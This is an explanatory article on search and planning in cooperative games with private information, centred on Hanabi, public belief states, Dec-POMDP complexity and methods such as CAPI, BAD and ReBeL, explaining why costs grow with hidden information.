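# Search in cooperative games with hidden information: why public-belief methods struggle as private information grows

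## What does it mean to search when teammates see different things?

Search, also called decision-time planning, means computing a better choice during play, just before acting. In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) credit it with the superhuman results in chess, Go and poker. Players compete against each other in those games. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same score, so they form a team, and the difficulty comes from what each of them can see.

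When teammates know different things, the soundest known way to search starts from public information and considers everything each player might privately know. It represents these possibilities as a public belief state, which is a probability distribution over all the players' situations. The computation required rises steeply with the amount of private information, so researchers have approximated this reasoning with neural networks and, more recently, planned only from the position a player actually occupies.

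Search is simple in chess. A program simulates moves and replies from the current position, evaluates the positions it reaches, and plays the move with the best value. Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote a chess program along these lines in 1948. This method works because a program can analyse each new position independently of the rest of the game, as Zhang and Sandholm (2026) point out in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. The best move doesn't depend on how the players reached the position or what they would have done in other positions.

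Private information removes that independence. A player who sees only part of the position must search from several possible positions, and how likely each one is depends on what her partner would have done in it. Her partner will also draw inferences from her move, based on the situations in which she would make it, and act on them. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a decision depends on the rules of play that everyone follows afterwards, and also on those they used, "and counterfactually would have used", up to and including that moment.

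### The rules of Hanabi

Most of the research on search in teams uses one card game, Hanabi. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5, which makes 25 different kinds of card. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only her partner sees them.

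On her turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint.** She spends one of the team's eight information tokens and names a colour or a rank that occurs in her partner's hand. She must point out every card that matches, so her partner also learns that the other cards do not.
- **Discard.** She puts one of her own cards face up on the discard pile, and the team regains a token. She may not do this while the team has all eight.
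- **Play.** She puts down one of her own cards. If it comes next in its colour, the stack grows. If it does not, the card goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.

After a discard or a play, she draws a new card. Completing a stack earns back a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has taken one last turn after someone draws the final card. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but some researchers count the cards it had already played, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

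Hints are scarce by design. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, work out that a team can give at most 29 in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards it wants to play. Players therefore have to read more into a hint than its literal content, and good ones do. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, went through 9,017 plays by people in two-player games online. Going by the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, 31.4% of those plays should have failed. Only 5.3% did. (The site's community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players probably do less well.)

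Bard and colleagues proposed the game as a test for AI because it combines full cooperation with hidden information, and because every message is also a move that uses up the turn. Their simulator takes about a tenth of a millisecond per turn. More recently, in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models each play the game in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, even though a team that ran out of lives kept its points. Those models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would play.

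Programs built for Hanabi score far higher, so close to the maximum of 25 that their progress is hard to judge. In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (2019), Lerer, Hu and colleagues raised the two-player average from 24.53 to 24.61, each figure accurate to about 0.01, by letting both players search instead of one. The share of perfect games rose from 71.1% to 75.5%, and the points lost per game fell by about a sixth, from 0.47 to 0.39. The room for improvement is smaller than 0.39 points because some shuffles make 25 impossible, and the highest achievable average was unknown. Ataraxos, the program of Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, has since reached 24.654, with 77.5% perfect games.

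### One turn, taken apart

Two players, Ana and Ben, have built the red stack to 1 and the blue stack to 3. Earlier hints have narrowed one of Ana's cards to red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. She can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in Ben's hand and the discard pile. Counting the remaining copies, as Fukushima and colleagues do for this same card, leaves eight physical cards that hers could be: two blue 4s, and one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, the blue 2 and the blue 5. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s would fit a stack, so playing the card has a three in eight chance of succeeding.

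Next, Ben names red, and the hint touches only that card. Taken literally, the hint is bad news, because it leaves four possible cards and only one, the red 2, is playable. Whether Ana should play the card depends on what she and Ben have agreed. The standard terms are easiest to define using this turn.

The *history* is the full course of the game so far, including information hidden from some or all players. It covers both hands, the order of the remaining deck, and every move. Ana knows only her *decision point*, which is everything she has seen and done. (Papers also call this an information state or an action-observation history.) Many histories fit the same decision point.

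A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action at each decision point. The *blueprint* is the policy the team agreed on before play, which search then tries to improve. Suppose this team's blueprint has Ben point to a single card by colour only if Ana can play it at once. Ben can see the card, and he would have done something else if it had been the red 3, 4 or 5, so it must be the red 2.

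Ana's *private belief* is her probability distribution over histories, given her decision point and the policies in use. She updates it by Bayes' rule. For each history *h* that she thought possible,

new belief in *h* ∝ old belief in *h* × probability that Ben's policy names red in *h*

and she then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Ben's hint has taken the chance that the card is playable from three in eight to certainty, where its literal content alone would have lowered it to one in four.

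This meaning comes from a code the players share, not from the word "red" itself. Bard and colleagues trained the same learning program many times and found that runs with similar scores used different codes. In one run, a colour hint meant the partner could probably discard her fourth card, while in another the choice of colour indicated which card to play. When they paired separately trained programs, scores fell sharply, for some pairs almost to zero.

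Now Ana can search. She draws a history from her private belief, tries an action in it, and simulates the rest of the game with both players following the blueprint. That simulated continuation is a *rollout*, and its final score is one estimate of how good the action is. She repeats this over many histories and averages. In symbols, the value of action *a* at her decision point *d* is

Q(*d*, *a*) = Σ b(*h* | *d*) × Q(*h*, *a*)

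where the sum runs over the histories that fit *d*, b is her private belief, and Q(*h*, *a*) is the expected score after taking *a* in history *h*. She plays the action with the highest value.

To simulate Ben, Ana needs to know what he has seen, because his policy depends on it. This is easier in Hanabi, where a player's only private observation is the partner's hand (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021, *Learned Belief Search*). So when Ana guesses her own five cards, she is also guessing what Ben sees. In general, a searching player has to guess everything her teammates have seen as well as the state of the game.

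The procedure resembles chess search with an average added, but it depends on the blueprint in ways that chess search does not. If Ana sampled from only the literal content of the hint, three in four rollouts would begin by losing a life, and she would hold the card back. If Ben had searched too and departed from the blueprint, her certainty about the red 2 would be misplaced, and she could not tell from her rollouts.

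Ben has a different problem. Say the card is a red 3 and the other red 3 is already in the discard pile. He wants Ana to keep hers, because the team would lose three points without it. He cannot tell her this by naming red, because she would play the card. He can learn that from his rollouts, but not that the team might do better if "red" meant "keep this". That scheme helps only if Ben also changes what he does when the card is a red 2, and Ana changes how she responds. His best action in one situation therefore depends on what he would do in others, including ones he can see have not arisen.

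### What nobody at the table knows

Ana does not know her own cards or the next card in the deck, but for search these are very different kinds of ignorance.

Ben can see Ana's cards, but she can't. His moves can depend on them, so she can learn about them from his moves, and any plan she makes has to allow for what he knows. Information that at least one player knows and at least one other does not is called *private information*, or non-public information. In Hanabi, unlike in most card games, Ben's private information is Ana's hand rather than his own.

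No player can see the order of the deck, so no move can depend on it and no hint can convey it. Ana can therefore treat it like dice and reshuffle the unseen cards in every rollout. This makes her estimates noisier, so she needs more rollouts to average out the noise, but she never has to consider what Ben would have done if the deck had been in a different order. She can no longer treat a card this way once somebody draws it. If Ana draws it, Ben can see it and might try to tell her what it is.

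### How hard the problem is in general

The standard formal model for such teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, the game is in one of a set of states, and each player receives her own observation and chooses an action based on her own observations so far. The players' actions, together with chance, determine the next state and a reward that the whole team shares. The task is to find the set of policies, one per player, that maximises the expected total reward.

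A special case, the Dec-MDP, requires that the players' observations taken together always pin down the state. Bard and colleagues place Hanabi here, because the players between them see every hand. (This counts future draws as chance events still to come, not as part of the present state.)

In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that both problems are NEXP-complete for two or more players, provided that the game lasts fewer steps than it has states. The question in each problem is whether some joint policy earns at least a given reward. NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine could settle in exponential time if it always guessed right, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. No algorithm can solve them in polynomial time. If NEXP is larger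 than ordinary exponential time, as complexity theorists believe, then even exponential time is too little in the worst case. With a single decision-maker, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if that player sees the whole state, and in exponential time if the player sees only part of it.

The proof is easiest to follow in the paper's first version, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman presented in 2000 and posted online in 2013. It starts from the puzzle of whether a large square board can be legally tiled, given some types of tile and rules about which may lie next to which. They turn this into a two-player game. Chance picks two squares and shows one to each player, and each names a tile for her own square without knowing the other's. The team loses a point if the players name different tiles for the same square, or name tiles for neighbouring squares that may not touch. To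 be certain of never losing a point, both players must answer from the same legal tiling of the entire board, and a short description can specify an exponentially large board. Each player's right answer for her square therefore depends on what both players would have said about all the squares that chance did not pick.

In that version, every two-player game in the proof had something hidden from both players. The 2002 proof also covers games where the two players see everything between them, as in two-player Hanabi. Both results describe the worst case over a class of problems as they grow, so they don't measure the difficulty of Hanabi itself, whose deck stays at 50 cards. But they make it unsurprising that search methods for teams take a blueprint as given and try to play somewhat better than it, rather than look for the best possible joint policy.

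## How can a team with private information plan as one player?

Suppose Ana picks heads or tails, Ben then picks without seeing her choice, and the team scores a point if they match. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) uses this game to show why a team can't value the last decision first and work back to the start, as a chess program can. Ben decides last, and the value of his decision is max(*p*, 1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that Ana picked heads. He can't compute that value without knowing her policy, so working backwards fails at the first step.

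Players can fix this by announcing their policies as they play. If Ana announces that she will pick heads, then heads is worth 1 to Ben and tails is worth 0. The announcement reveals her choice in this game because she has no private information. In a game where she has private information, she announces a rule for how she will act on anything she might have seen, and Ben learns the rule without learning what she saw.

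Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) turned this idea into a general method in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. They wrote for control engineers, whose systems, such as sensor networks and power grids, can have several controllers that act on different measurements but share one objective. The same mathematics applies to a team playing a card game.

### An imagined coordinator

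The method adds an imaginary coordinator who sees only what is public. In a card game she sees the moves and the cards on the table, but no hidden hands. She can't simply name a good action, because the right action depends on cards she can't see. What she can do is issue a *prescription*: a complete instruction to one player that names an action for every decision point in that player's *range*. The range is the set of decision points the player could be at, judging by public information alone. Play then goes as follows:

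1. The coordinator starts with a public belief state, which is a probability distribution over all the players' decision points, given only public information and the policies played so far.
2. She uses it to choose a prescription for each player who is about to act.
3. Each of those players looks up her own decision point in her prescription and takes the action it names.
4. The coordinator sees the public result, updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and starts again.

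Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) explain in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that each player can run an identical copy of the coordinator's program, so nobody has to act as the coordinator. Every copy receives the same public information and computes the same prescriptions, so the players don't need to exchange messages about them. Ben knows the whole rule that Ana is following, but not which line of it she is using.

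A history fixes every player's decision point, so the coordinator can keep her belief as a distribution *b* over histories. Suppose it is Ana's turn, her prescription is γ, and everyone sees her take action *a*. Write *d*(*h*) for Ana's decision point in history *h*. The update is

new *b*(*h*) = *b*(*h*) × [γ(*d*(*h*)) = *a*] ÷ Σ *b*(*h*′) × [γ(*d*(*h*′)) = *a*]

where the sum runs over all histories *h*′ that were possible before the move, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. In words, the coordinator strikes out every history in which Ana would have done something else, and rescales what remains. If a chance event follows, such as drawing a card, she extends each surviving history by the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and strikes out any that conflict with what everyone can see.

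This is the same use of Bayes' rule as when Ana worked out from Ben's hint that she held the red 2, except that the coordinator has to allow for every hand that either player might be looking at. A player can recover her private belief from the public one by dropping the histories that don't fit what she has seen and rescaling the remaining probabilities. If each player reasoned only from her own belief, Ana would need beliefs about Ben's beliefs, and about his beliefs about hers, and so on. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the public belief avoids this regress. Both players can compute it and get the same answer.

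### Red or blue

A game with two colours is small enough to solve by hand. Chance shows Ana red or blue with equal probability, and she plays left or right. Ben sees only her move and guesses the colour, and the team scores a point if he is right. Ana has two actions to choose from for each of the two colours, so there are four prescriptions.

| Ana's prescription | Belief after left | Belief after right | Value |
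|---|---|---|---|
| Left if red, right if blue | certainly red | certainly blue | 1 |
| Right if red, left if blue | certainly blue | certainly red | 1 |
| Always left | even | (never happens) | 0.5 |
| Always right | (never happens) | even | 0.5 |

If Ana plays left under "left if red, right if blue", the update multiplies the 0.5 probability of red by 1 and the 0.5 probability of blue by 0, so after rescaling the coordinator is certain of red. Under "always left", the update multiplies both by 1, and the belief stays at 0.5 each.

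The coordinator can now calculate the values by working backwards. Ben has no private information, so his prescription is a single guess. If the coordinator assigns probability *x* to red, she has him guess the likelier colour. That guess is worth max(*x*, 1 − *x*), which is 1 when she is certain and 0.5 when both colours are equally likely. The value of Ana's prescription is the average of these values over the moves it might produce, weighted by each move's probability.

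Suppose Ana has seen red. She does the same thing under "left if red, right if blue" and "always left", yet the first is worth 1 to the team and the second 0.5. The two differ only in what she would have done with blue, but that determines what Ben can infer when she chooses left. The coordinator therefore can't assign a value to "left with red" without also planning for hands that the player does not hold. Foerster and colleagues call the prescription's entries for those hands "counterfactual actions".

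In the same game, a team can miss the best plan if its members improve their play one at a time. Suppose the blueprint has Ana always play left and Ben always guess red, which scores 0.5. If only Ana changes and starts to signal, Ben still guesses red and the score stays at 0.5. If only Ben changes, he is still guessing without a signal. Getting from 0.5 to 1 takes a *joint deviation*, a change of plan by two or more players that raises the score only if all of them make it. The coordinator finds it because she evaluates each prescription for Ana by assuming that Ben's prescription will be the best reply to it. Nayyar and colleagues contrast this with the older practice of improving one player's strategy while holding the others fixed, then moving on to the next player. That procedure stops when no single player can raise the score by changing strategy, and the score may then be well below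 the team's best.

The two signalling prescriptions tie, so Ana's and Ben's copies of the program must pick the same one. If they pick different ones, Ben guesses wrong every time and the team scores 0. Identical copies can avoid this by breaking the tie with any fixed rule. Players who haven't agreed on a program beforehand have no shared rule to use, so the method doesn't help with the problem Bard and colleagues found when they paired separately trained Hanabi programs.

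### Why the team gives nothing up

Nayyar and colleagues prove that the best result a team can achieve stays the same when it hands control to a coordinator who sees less than any of the players.

They first show that the coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning by a single decision-maker. In a POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see the state directly, and what happens next depends only on the current state, her latest action and chance. The coordinator's hidden state is the state of the game together with each player's private information, and her action is the set of prescriptions. Because the players just follow the prescriptions, the next state and the reward depend only on that hidden state, the prescriptions and chance.

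It was already known that the planner in a POMDP can choose on the basis of her current belief alone and lose nothing by it. She can find the best choice by working backwards through

V(*b*) = max over γ of E[reward + V(*b*′)]

where *b* is her belief now, *b*′ is her belief after the next public result, and E is the average over what might happen. Nothing about her own belief is hidden from her. If she treats the belief as the state, she has a fully observed problem, much as in chess, and researchers call it the public belief Markov decision process.

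It remains to show that this problem and the team's original one have the same solutions. Take any policy for the team. For each body of public information, the coordinator can hand every player the part of that policy that applies. Conversely, the players can carry out any strategy of the coordinator's, since they can work out her prescriptions from public information. Now fix all the chance events in advance and run both versions. The first observations are the same, so the first actions are too, and so is everything after them up to the final score. (The proof deals with policies that involve no randomness. A team loses nothing by this restriction, because a random mixture of policies never scores more on average than the best policy in it.)

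The paper opens with an example of the saving. Two players each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A full strategy names an action for each of the four combinations of bits, so each player has 16 strategies and the team has 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator handles the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value, a player has only four prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, so she compares 32 in all. All of this saving comes from the shared bit, so with nothing public she would have to compare every pair of strategies.

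The proof requires public information to stay public. If part of the shared record were forgotten, the coordinator could no longer update her belief from one step to the next.

Planning as one player also doesn't let teammates see each other's private information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with two rescuers and a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time, then chooses a door. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. A planner who saw both signals could average 6. If the rescuers lose 2 points for choosing different doors, the best prescriptions have both follow their signals, for an average of 5.36. If they lose 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and they do better to ignore them and agree on a door in advance, for an average of 0.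 The coordinator finds the best plan in either case, but both plans average less than 6 because each rescuer still sees only one signal.

The equivalence also holds only for teams. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues show how it fails between opponents, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever somebody plays scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Once the first player has announced that policy, every reply does equally well against it, so the second player can choose rock every time without doing worse. Always choosing rock is therefore part of a solution to the game with announcements, but an opponent can exploit it in the game without them. Teammates have no reason to exploit one another, so announcing policies is harmless for them.

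### Planning with nothing public

Two papers presented at the same conference in 2013 reached a similar reduction while studying Dec-POMDPs, the general model of teams from the previous section. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2013), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, imagine a planner who works before play begins, observes nothing during it, and knows only the rules that the players are following. Her counterpart to the public belief is the *occupancy state*, a probability distribution over the state of the game and everything that all the players have seen and done. The current occupancy state and the players' next set of rules fully determine the next occupancy state, because the distribution already accounts for every possible chance outcome. The paper proves that solving the planner's problem solves the original one. In a Dec-POMDP, the best decisions at each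 stage depend on all the rules the team used earlier. Oliehoek (2013), in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, shows that a summary statistic can replace those earlier rules.

Garrido-Merchán describes the occupancy state as the coordinator's belief in the special case where nothing is public. In the red-and-blue game, Dibangoye's planner would have to write Ben a rule for both left and right before the game started, whereas the coordinator can wait for Ana's move and then plan only from the resulting belief. This difference matters for search because a program that searches during play also needs to start planning again from the public belief it has reached.

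Dibangoye and colleagues prove that the value of an occupancy state is piecewise linear and convex, which means that its graph is made of flat pieces that together form a bowl. (The simplest example is the value max(*x*, 1 − *x*) from the red-and-blue game, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at 0.5.) Existing solvers for single-planner problems rely on that shape, so they can be used here too. The distributions still range over complete histories, and the paper keeps them manageable by merging histories that give a player the same information about everything else. Even so, as of 2021 the methods descended from this work had mostly been applied to games with a few hundred states and fewer than ten actions, according to Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues. A later paper in this line, *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024), shows that the planner can choose the players'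 rules one after another, instead of all at once, and still reach the optimum.

### Learning to prescribe in small games

Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues first tested whether the reduction helps in practice on the Tiny Hanabi Suite, six games that Neil Burch and Nolan Bard designed. These games resemble the red-and-blue game. A dealer gives each of two players one card out of two or three. The first player takes one of two or three actions, the second sees it and then acts, and a table gives the team's score for each combination of cards and actions.

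The experiment used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation and corrects the estimates by trial and error. When the situations were public beliefs and the actions were prescriptions, Q-learning solved all six games, meaning it found an optimal joint policy. When each player ran Q-learning on her own decision points and treated her partner as part of the environment, it solved three. Of four other methods in which players learn from their own decision points, three solved four games each and one solved only one. Nine settings were available for each method, and the results are averages over 32 runs.

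The game labelled E shows how the other methods can go wrong. Both players have two possible cards and three actions. If both always take the middle action, the team scores 8 whatever the cards are. It can score 10 if the first player signals her card by using a different outer action for each, and the second player combines that signal with his own card. If she signals but he keeps taking his middle action, the team scores 0. If he leaves his middle action but she keeps taking hers, it scores 4. To get from 8 to 10, both players therefore have to change strategy together, because either one changing alone lowers the score.

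A table soon becomes too big, because the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the range. For larger games, the same paper introduces CAPI, short for cooperative approximate policy iteration. It replaces the full list of prescriptions with a sample and estimates the values with a neural network. At each public belief state, it does the following:

1. A policy proposes 10,000 sets of prescriptions.
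2. For each set, the program computes the expected immediate reward, every public result that could follow, and the belief that each result would leave.
3. A value network estimates what each of those beliefs is worth, and the program averages the estimates according to how likely the results are.
4. The program takes the highest-scoring set, and trains the policy to propose it more often and the value network to predict its score.

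The policy picks the action for each decision point independently, so it has to store only one probability per action at each decision point, instead of one for every possible prescription. But this means it can't represent some sensible mixtures of prescriptions. In the red-and-blue game, the policy can't propose each of the two signalling prescriptions half the time. If it gives left and right equal chances for each colour, half of its proposals are the useless constant prescriptions. CAPI can tolerate this because it scores complete prescriptions before choosing one, so it needs only a few good ones among the 10,000.

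CAPI's first test was Trade Comm, a game for two players. Each player privately receives one of 12 items. Each in turn says one of 12 words that the other can hear, and then both privately request one of 144 possible trades. They score 1 if both request the trade that swaps their items, and 0 otherwise. There are just enough words to name every item, so players with a perfect code always score 1. Without any coordination, the best possible average is 1/144. CAPI found a perfect code in 30 of 32 runs and came close in the other two. The five rival methods never found one.

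In the second test, Abstracted Tiny Bridge, two players each get one of 12 hands and bid to choose a contract. Each bid gives information about the bidder's hand but leaves fewer bids available. The game has more than 50,000 states, while the largest game in many earlier Dec-POMDP papers had 256. CAPI found an optimal policy in 18 of 32 runs, and the methods compared with it never found one.

The number of solved runs is better evidence than the number of episodes, which isn't comparable across methods. CAPI needed far fewer episodes in both tests (2,000 in Trade Comm, where the others had as many as 100 million), but each of its episodes plays out every public result that could occur, while the other methods play a single game per episode. The solved runs support using public beliefs to find good codes in games where a program can still list each player's range. Two-player Hanabi is much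 too large for CAPI, as its designers acknowledge.

### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Two years earlier, Foerster and colleagues had applied public beliefs to full two-player Hanabi by approximating much more. In their program, the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), a neural network acts as the coordinator. It takes the public belief and one possible private observation, and outputs a probability for each action. Running it on every possible observation would produce a complete prescription.

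A program has to vary its behaviour to discover new codes, but if Ana chooses at random between left and right, Ben learns nothing from her move. BAD therefore chooses a whole rule at random, with one definite action for each possible observation. The players share the random seed before the game, so Ben knows exactly which rule Ana is following even while the team experiments.

The larger approximation is in the belief. Two players' hands can start out in tens of trillions of combinations, so BAD keeps a separate distribution for each card position instead of tracking combinations, and treats the positions as nearly independent. The belief that a position holds a particular card is proportional to the product of three numbers: how many copies of the card are still unaccounted for, whether the hints allow it (1 or 0), and how well it explains the moves so far.

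The last of these involves the update by Bayes' rule. After each move, the program samples complete hands from its current belief, 3,000 in training and 20,000 in the final tests. For each position and each card, it takes the samples with that card in that position and calculates the share in which the prescription would have produced the player's move. It then multiplies the running score for that card by this share.

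Treating positions as independent produces errors even in simple cases. There is only one red 5, so if one position almost certainly holds it, the others almost certainly don't. BAD partly corrects for this by taking the number of copies of each card still unaccounted for and subtracting the expected number in the other positions. It repeats this calculation several times.

Across 100,000 games, BAD averaged 24.174 points and played 58.6% perfect games. A recurrent neural network, which has a memory of past moves but no explicit update for what they imply, averaged 23.919 points with 47.5% perfect games when it received the same card counts and hints with the same correction. FireFlower, the best hand-written program at the time, averaged 23.37 points with 52.6% perfect games. These averages include the points of teams that lost their third life. Under the published rules, BAD scored 23.917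 and FireFlower 22.56. Later programs have exceeded all of these figures. It is hard to say with confidence what caused the gap between BAD and the recurrent network, because each score belongs to the best program from its own group of training runs, and the reported margin of error (about 0.004) covers luck in the shuffles but not in training.

The belief itself gives more direct evidence that the method worked as its designers intended. About 40% of the information it contained about the hidden cards came from conventions, and the rest came from card counting and the literal content of hints. In one convention that is easy to interpret, when a player hinted red or yellow, her partner's next action was to play his newest card more than 80% of the time.

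BAD plays the prescription that its network produces, without comparing alternatives by looking ahead to the beliefs they would leave. It therefore learns a policy on public beliefs but doesn't search during play. Lerer and colleagues' program does search in Hanabi, but it has to be given a blueprint to start from. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues report that BAD, surprisingly, can't solve game E, which has only two cards and three actions. The lack of lookahead probably explains this failure. Early in training, the second player's replies are close to random. Against random replies, the first player's middle action averages 5.3 points and her signalling actions at most 3.3. A method that improves its policy by small steps will move towards the middle action and the safe 8, and from there every small step towards the 10 loses points.

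## Why does the cost grow so quickly with hidden information?

A coordinator who sees only public information has to plan for every decision point in a player's range, although the player is at only one of them. The range grows with the players' private information. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Two players each roll two dice, one in the open and one that only the roller sees. A player who looks at her own hidden die has six histories to consider, one for each value of the other player's hidden die. The coordinator sees neither hidden die and has to consider all 36 combinations.

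A player who searches with public beliefs has to store a probability for every possibility. To update those probabilities, she has to work out what the policy would have done at every decision point in the range. She also has to choose a good action for each of them. If the range contains *n* decision points, storage and updating grow roughly in proportion to *n*, provided the policy takes little computation to consult. The work of choosing can grow exponentially in *n*, because with *k* actions available at each decision point there are *k^n* possible combinations.

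### Storing, updating and choosing

The probabilities are only a small part of what a Hanabi program has to store. The partner's policy is usually a recurrent neural network, and its memory of the game depends on the cards the partner has seen. To predict the partner's move for every hand he might be seeing, the program may therefore keep a separate copy of that memory for each hand. In an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, a layer of 512 units holds 1,024 numbers, so the copies take about a thousand times as much room as the probabilities. Hu and colleagues point out that this storage grows exponentially with the number of cards in a hand.

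Updating the beliefs after each move requires evaluating the policy once for every possibility. If the player who moved was following the blueprint, each evaluation is one run of a network or a hand-written rule. Lerer and colleagues needed about 2 million of these per game when only one player searched, which took less computation than their rollouts. But if the player who moved had searched, her partner has to repeat the search at every other decision point in her range to find out what she would have chosen there, or he can't interpret the move. Lerer and colleagues estimate that in two-player Hanabi this could take up to 10 million times as much computation as a single search.

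She has to do the same work herself, even though she knows which decision point she is at, because later searches by either player depend on the full prescription. Hu and colleagues use 10,000 rollouts to choose one move. Using that many for each of 10 million decision points would take 100 billion. A program limited to 10,000 rollouts in total would have seven or eight for each private hand in Texas hold'em, but only about one for every thousand hands in Hanabi. Sokota, Farina and colleagues identify having to divide computation in this way as the basic limitation of planning from public belief states.

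A player who searches alone while her partner follows the blueprint avoids most of this work. She must still store and update a list of the hands she might hold, but she chooses an action for only one decision point.

### How many possibilities there are

The table gives the largest possible range for one player in several games.

| Game | What one player privately knows | Decision points in her range, at most |
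|---|---|---|
| Chess | Nothing | 1 |
| Texas hold'em | Her two cards | 1,326 |
| Two-player Hanabi, five-card hands | Her partner's hand | 9.8 million |
| Two-player Hanabi, six-card hands | Her partner's hand | 244 million |
| Two-player Hanabi, seven-card hands | Her partner's hand | 6.1 billion |
| Stratego | How she arranged her 40 pieces | More than 10³³ |

The hold'em figure is the number of ways to draw two cards from 52. The Hanabi figures are 25⁵, 25⁶ and 25⁷, since each position could hold any of 25 kinds of card. The order of the cards counts because a player must say which position she is playing from. The Hanabi figures are slightly too high because they ignore the number of copies of each card. The real deck allows 8.96 million ordered five-card hands before anyone has seen a card.

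In the board game Stratego, each player sets up an army whose pieces the opponent can't identify until they fight. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues put the number of possible arrangements at about 10^33. At one byte each, a full list would fill a billion trillion terabytes, so a planner can't start by listing the whole range of arrangements.

These numbers depend little on how large or difficult a game is in other ways. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but both players see all of them, so the range never contains more than one decision point. Increasing a Hanabi hand from five cards to six leaves the 50-card deck and the turns unchanged but multiplies the range by 25. The undrawn cards don't add to the range because nobody can act on them.

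Small games can also have a lot of hidden information. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the board has only nine squares, but the players can't see each other's marks. Sokota, Farina and colleagues describe the game as having virtually no public information and consider public-belief methods essentially inapplicable to it.

### Looking further ahead

Choosing actions for a whole range takes the least computation if everyone will follow the blueprint after the current move. Ben then responds to Ana's move by a fixed rule, so what she would do at one decision point can't change the value of an action at another. The coordinator can pick the best of *k* actions separately at each of *n* decision points, which takes *n* × *k* comparisons.

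This shortcut misses new signals, as the red-and-blue game showed. To find them, the coordinator has to compare complete prescriptions. Each of the *n* decision points can be filled in *k* ways, so there are *kⁿ* prescriptions to compare.

With two colours and two actions, there were only four prescriptions. In Trade Comm, where players use one of 12 words to name one of 12 items, the first speaker has 12¹², or 8.9 trillion. Only about one in 18,600 of these gives every item its own word. If CAPI drew its 10,000 prescriptions uniformly at random, it would find such a code in only about 40% of attempts, so it depends on a trained policy to propose good ones. With three actions in hold'em, the number of prescriptions has 633 digits. With 20 actions in five-card Hanabi, it has about 12.7 million digits.

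If several players act at once, the exponent is the sum of the lengths of their ranges. For *N* players with ranges of length *n*, Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues give the number of joint prescriptions as *k* to the power *N* × *n*. CAPI treats decision points independently, so its policy only has to store *k* × *N* × *n* numbers, but CAPI still has to find a good prescription among all the possible ones.

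Each extra move of lookahead multiplies the work again. In game E from the Tiny Hanabi Suite, each player has two possible cards and three actions, so the first player has nine prescriptions. Three of them assign the same action to both cards and can produce only one public move each, while the other six can each produce two. The coordinator therefore has to plan for 15 resulting beliefs. The second player has nine prescriptions at each belief, so looking two moves ahead involves 135 combinations, compared with nine for one move. In a longer game, another move can multiply the total by as much as *kⁿ* × *k*, the number of prescriptions times the number of public results, before counting any chance events.

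According to *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021), a Hanabi player searching alone compares about 20 actions, but looking two moves ahead, one for each player, would mean comparing about 20²⁰ joint policies, or 10²⁶. This counts the ways to assign one of 20 replies to each of 20 first moves, without letting the reply depend on private cards.

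### Why poker was manageable

In hold'em, a player's range, the set of private hands they might hold, is small and doesn't grow during play. Each player gets only two private cards, dealt at the start, and every bet is public. As cards appear on the table, the number of possible private hands falls from 1,326 to 1,081. That is few enough for a planner to keep a probability for each hand and work out a sensible response with each.

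Brown and colleagues give the numbers for a simpler game, in which each player has one private card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. A public belief state consists of the public moves and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. If players may randomize their moves, a prescription consists of 156 probabilities, three for each card.

Even with short ranges, poker has far too many prescriptions to search through, since their number has 633 digits. Poker programs don't have to list them, because planning from a public belief state is a convex optimisation problem in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. A program can therefore start from rough probabilities and reach a solution through many small corrections. The work in each round of corrections depends on the number of hands rather than the number of prescriptions. Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, beat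 a top professional over 7,500 hands of two-player hold'em and never needed more than five seconds for a decision.

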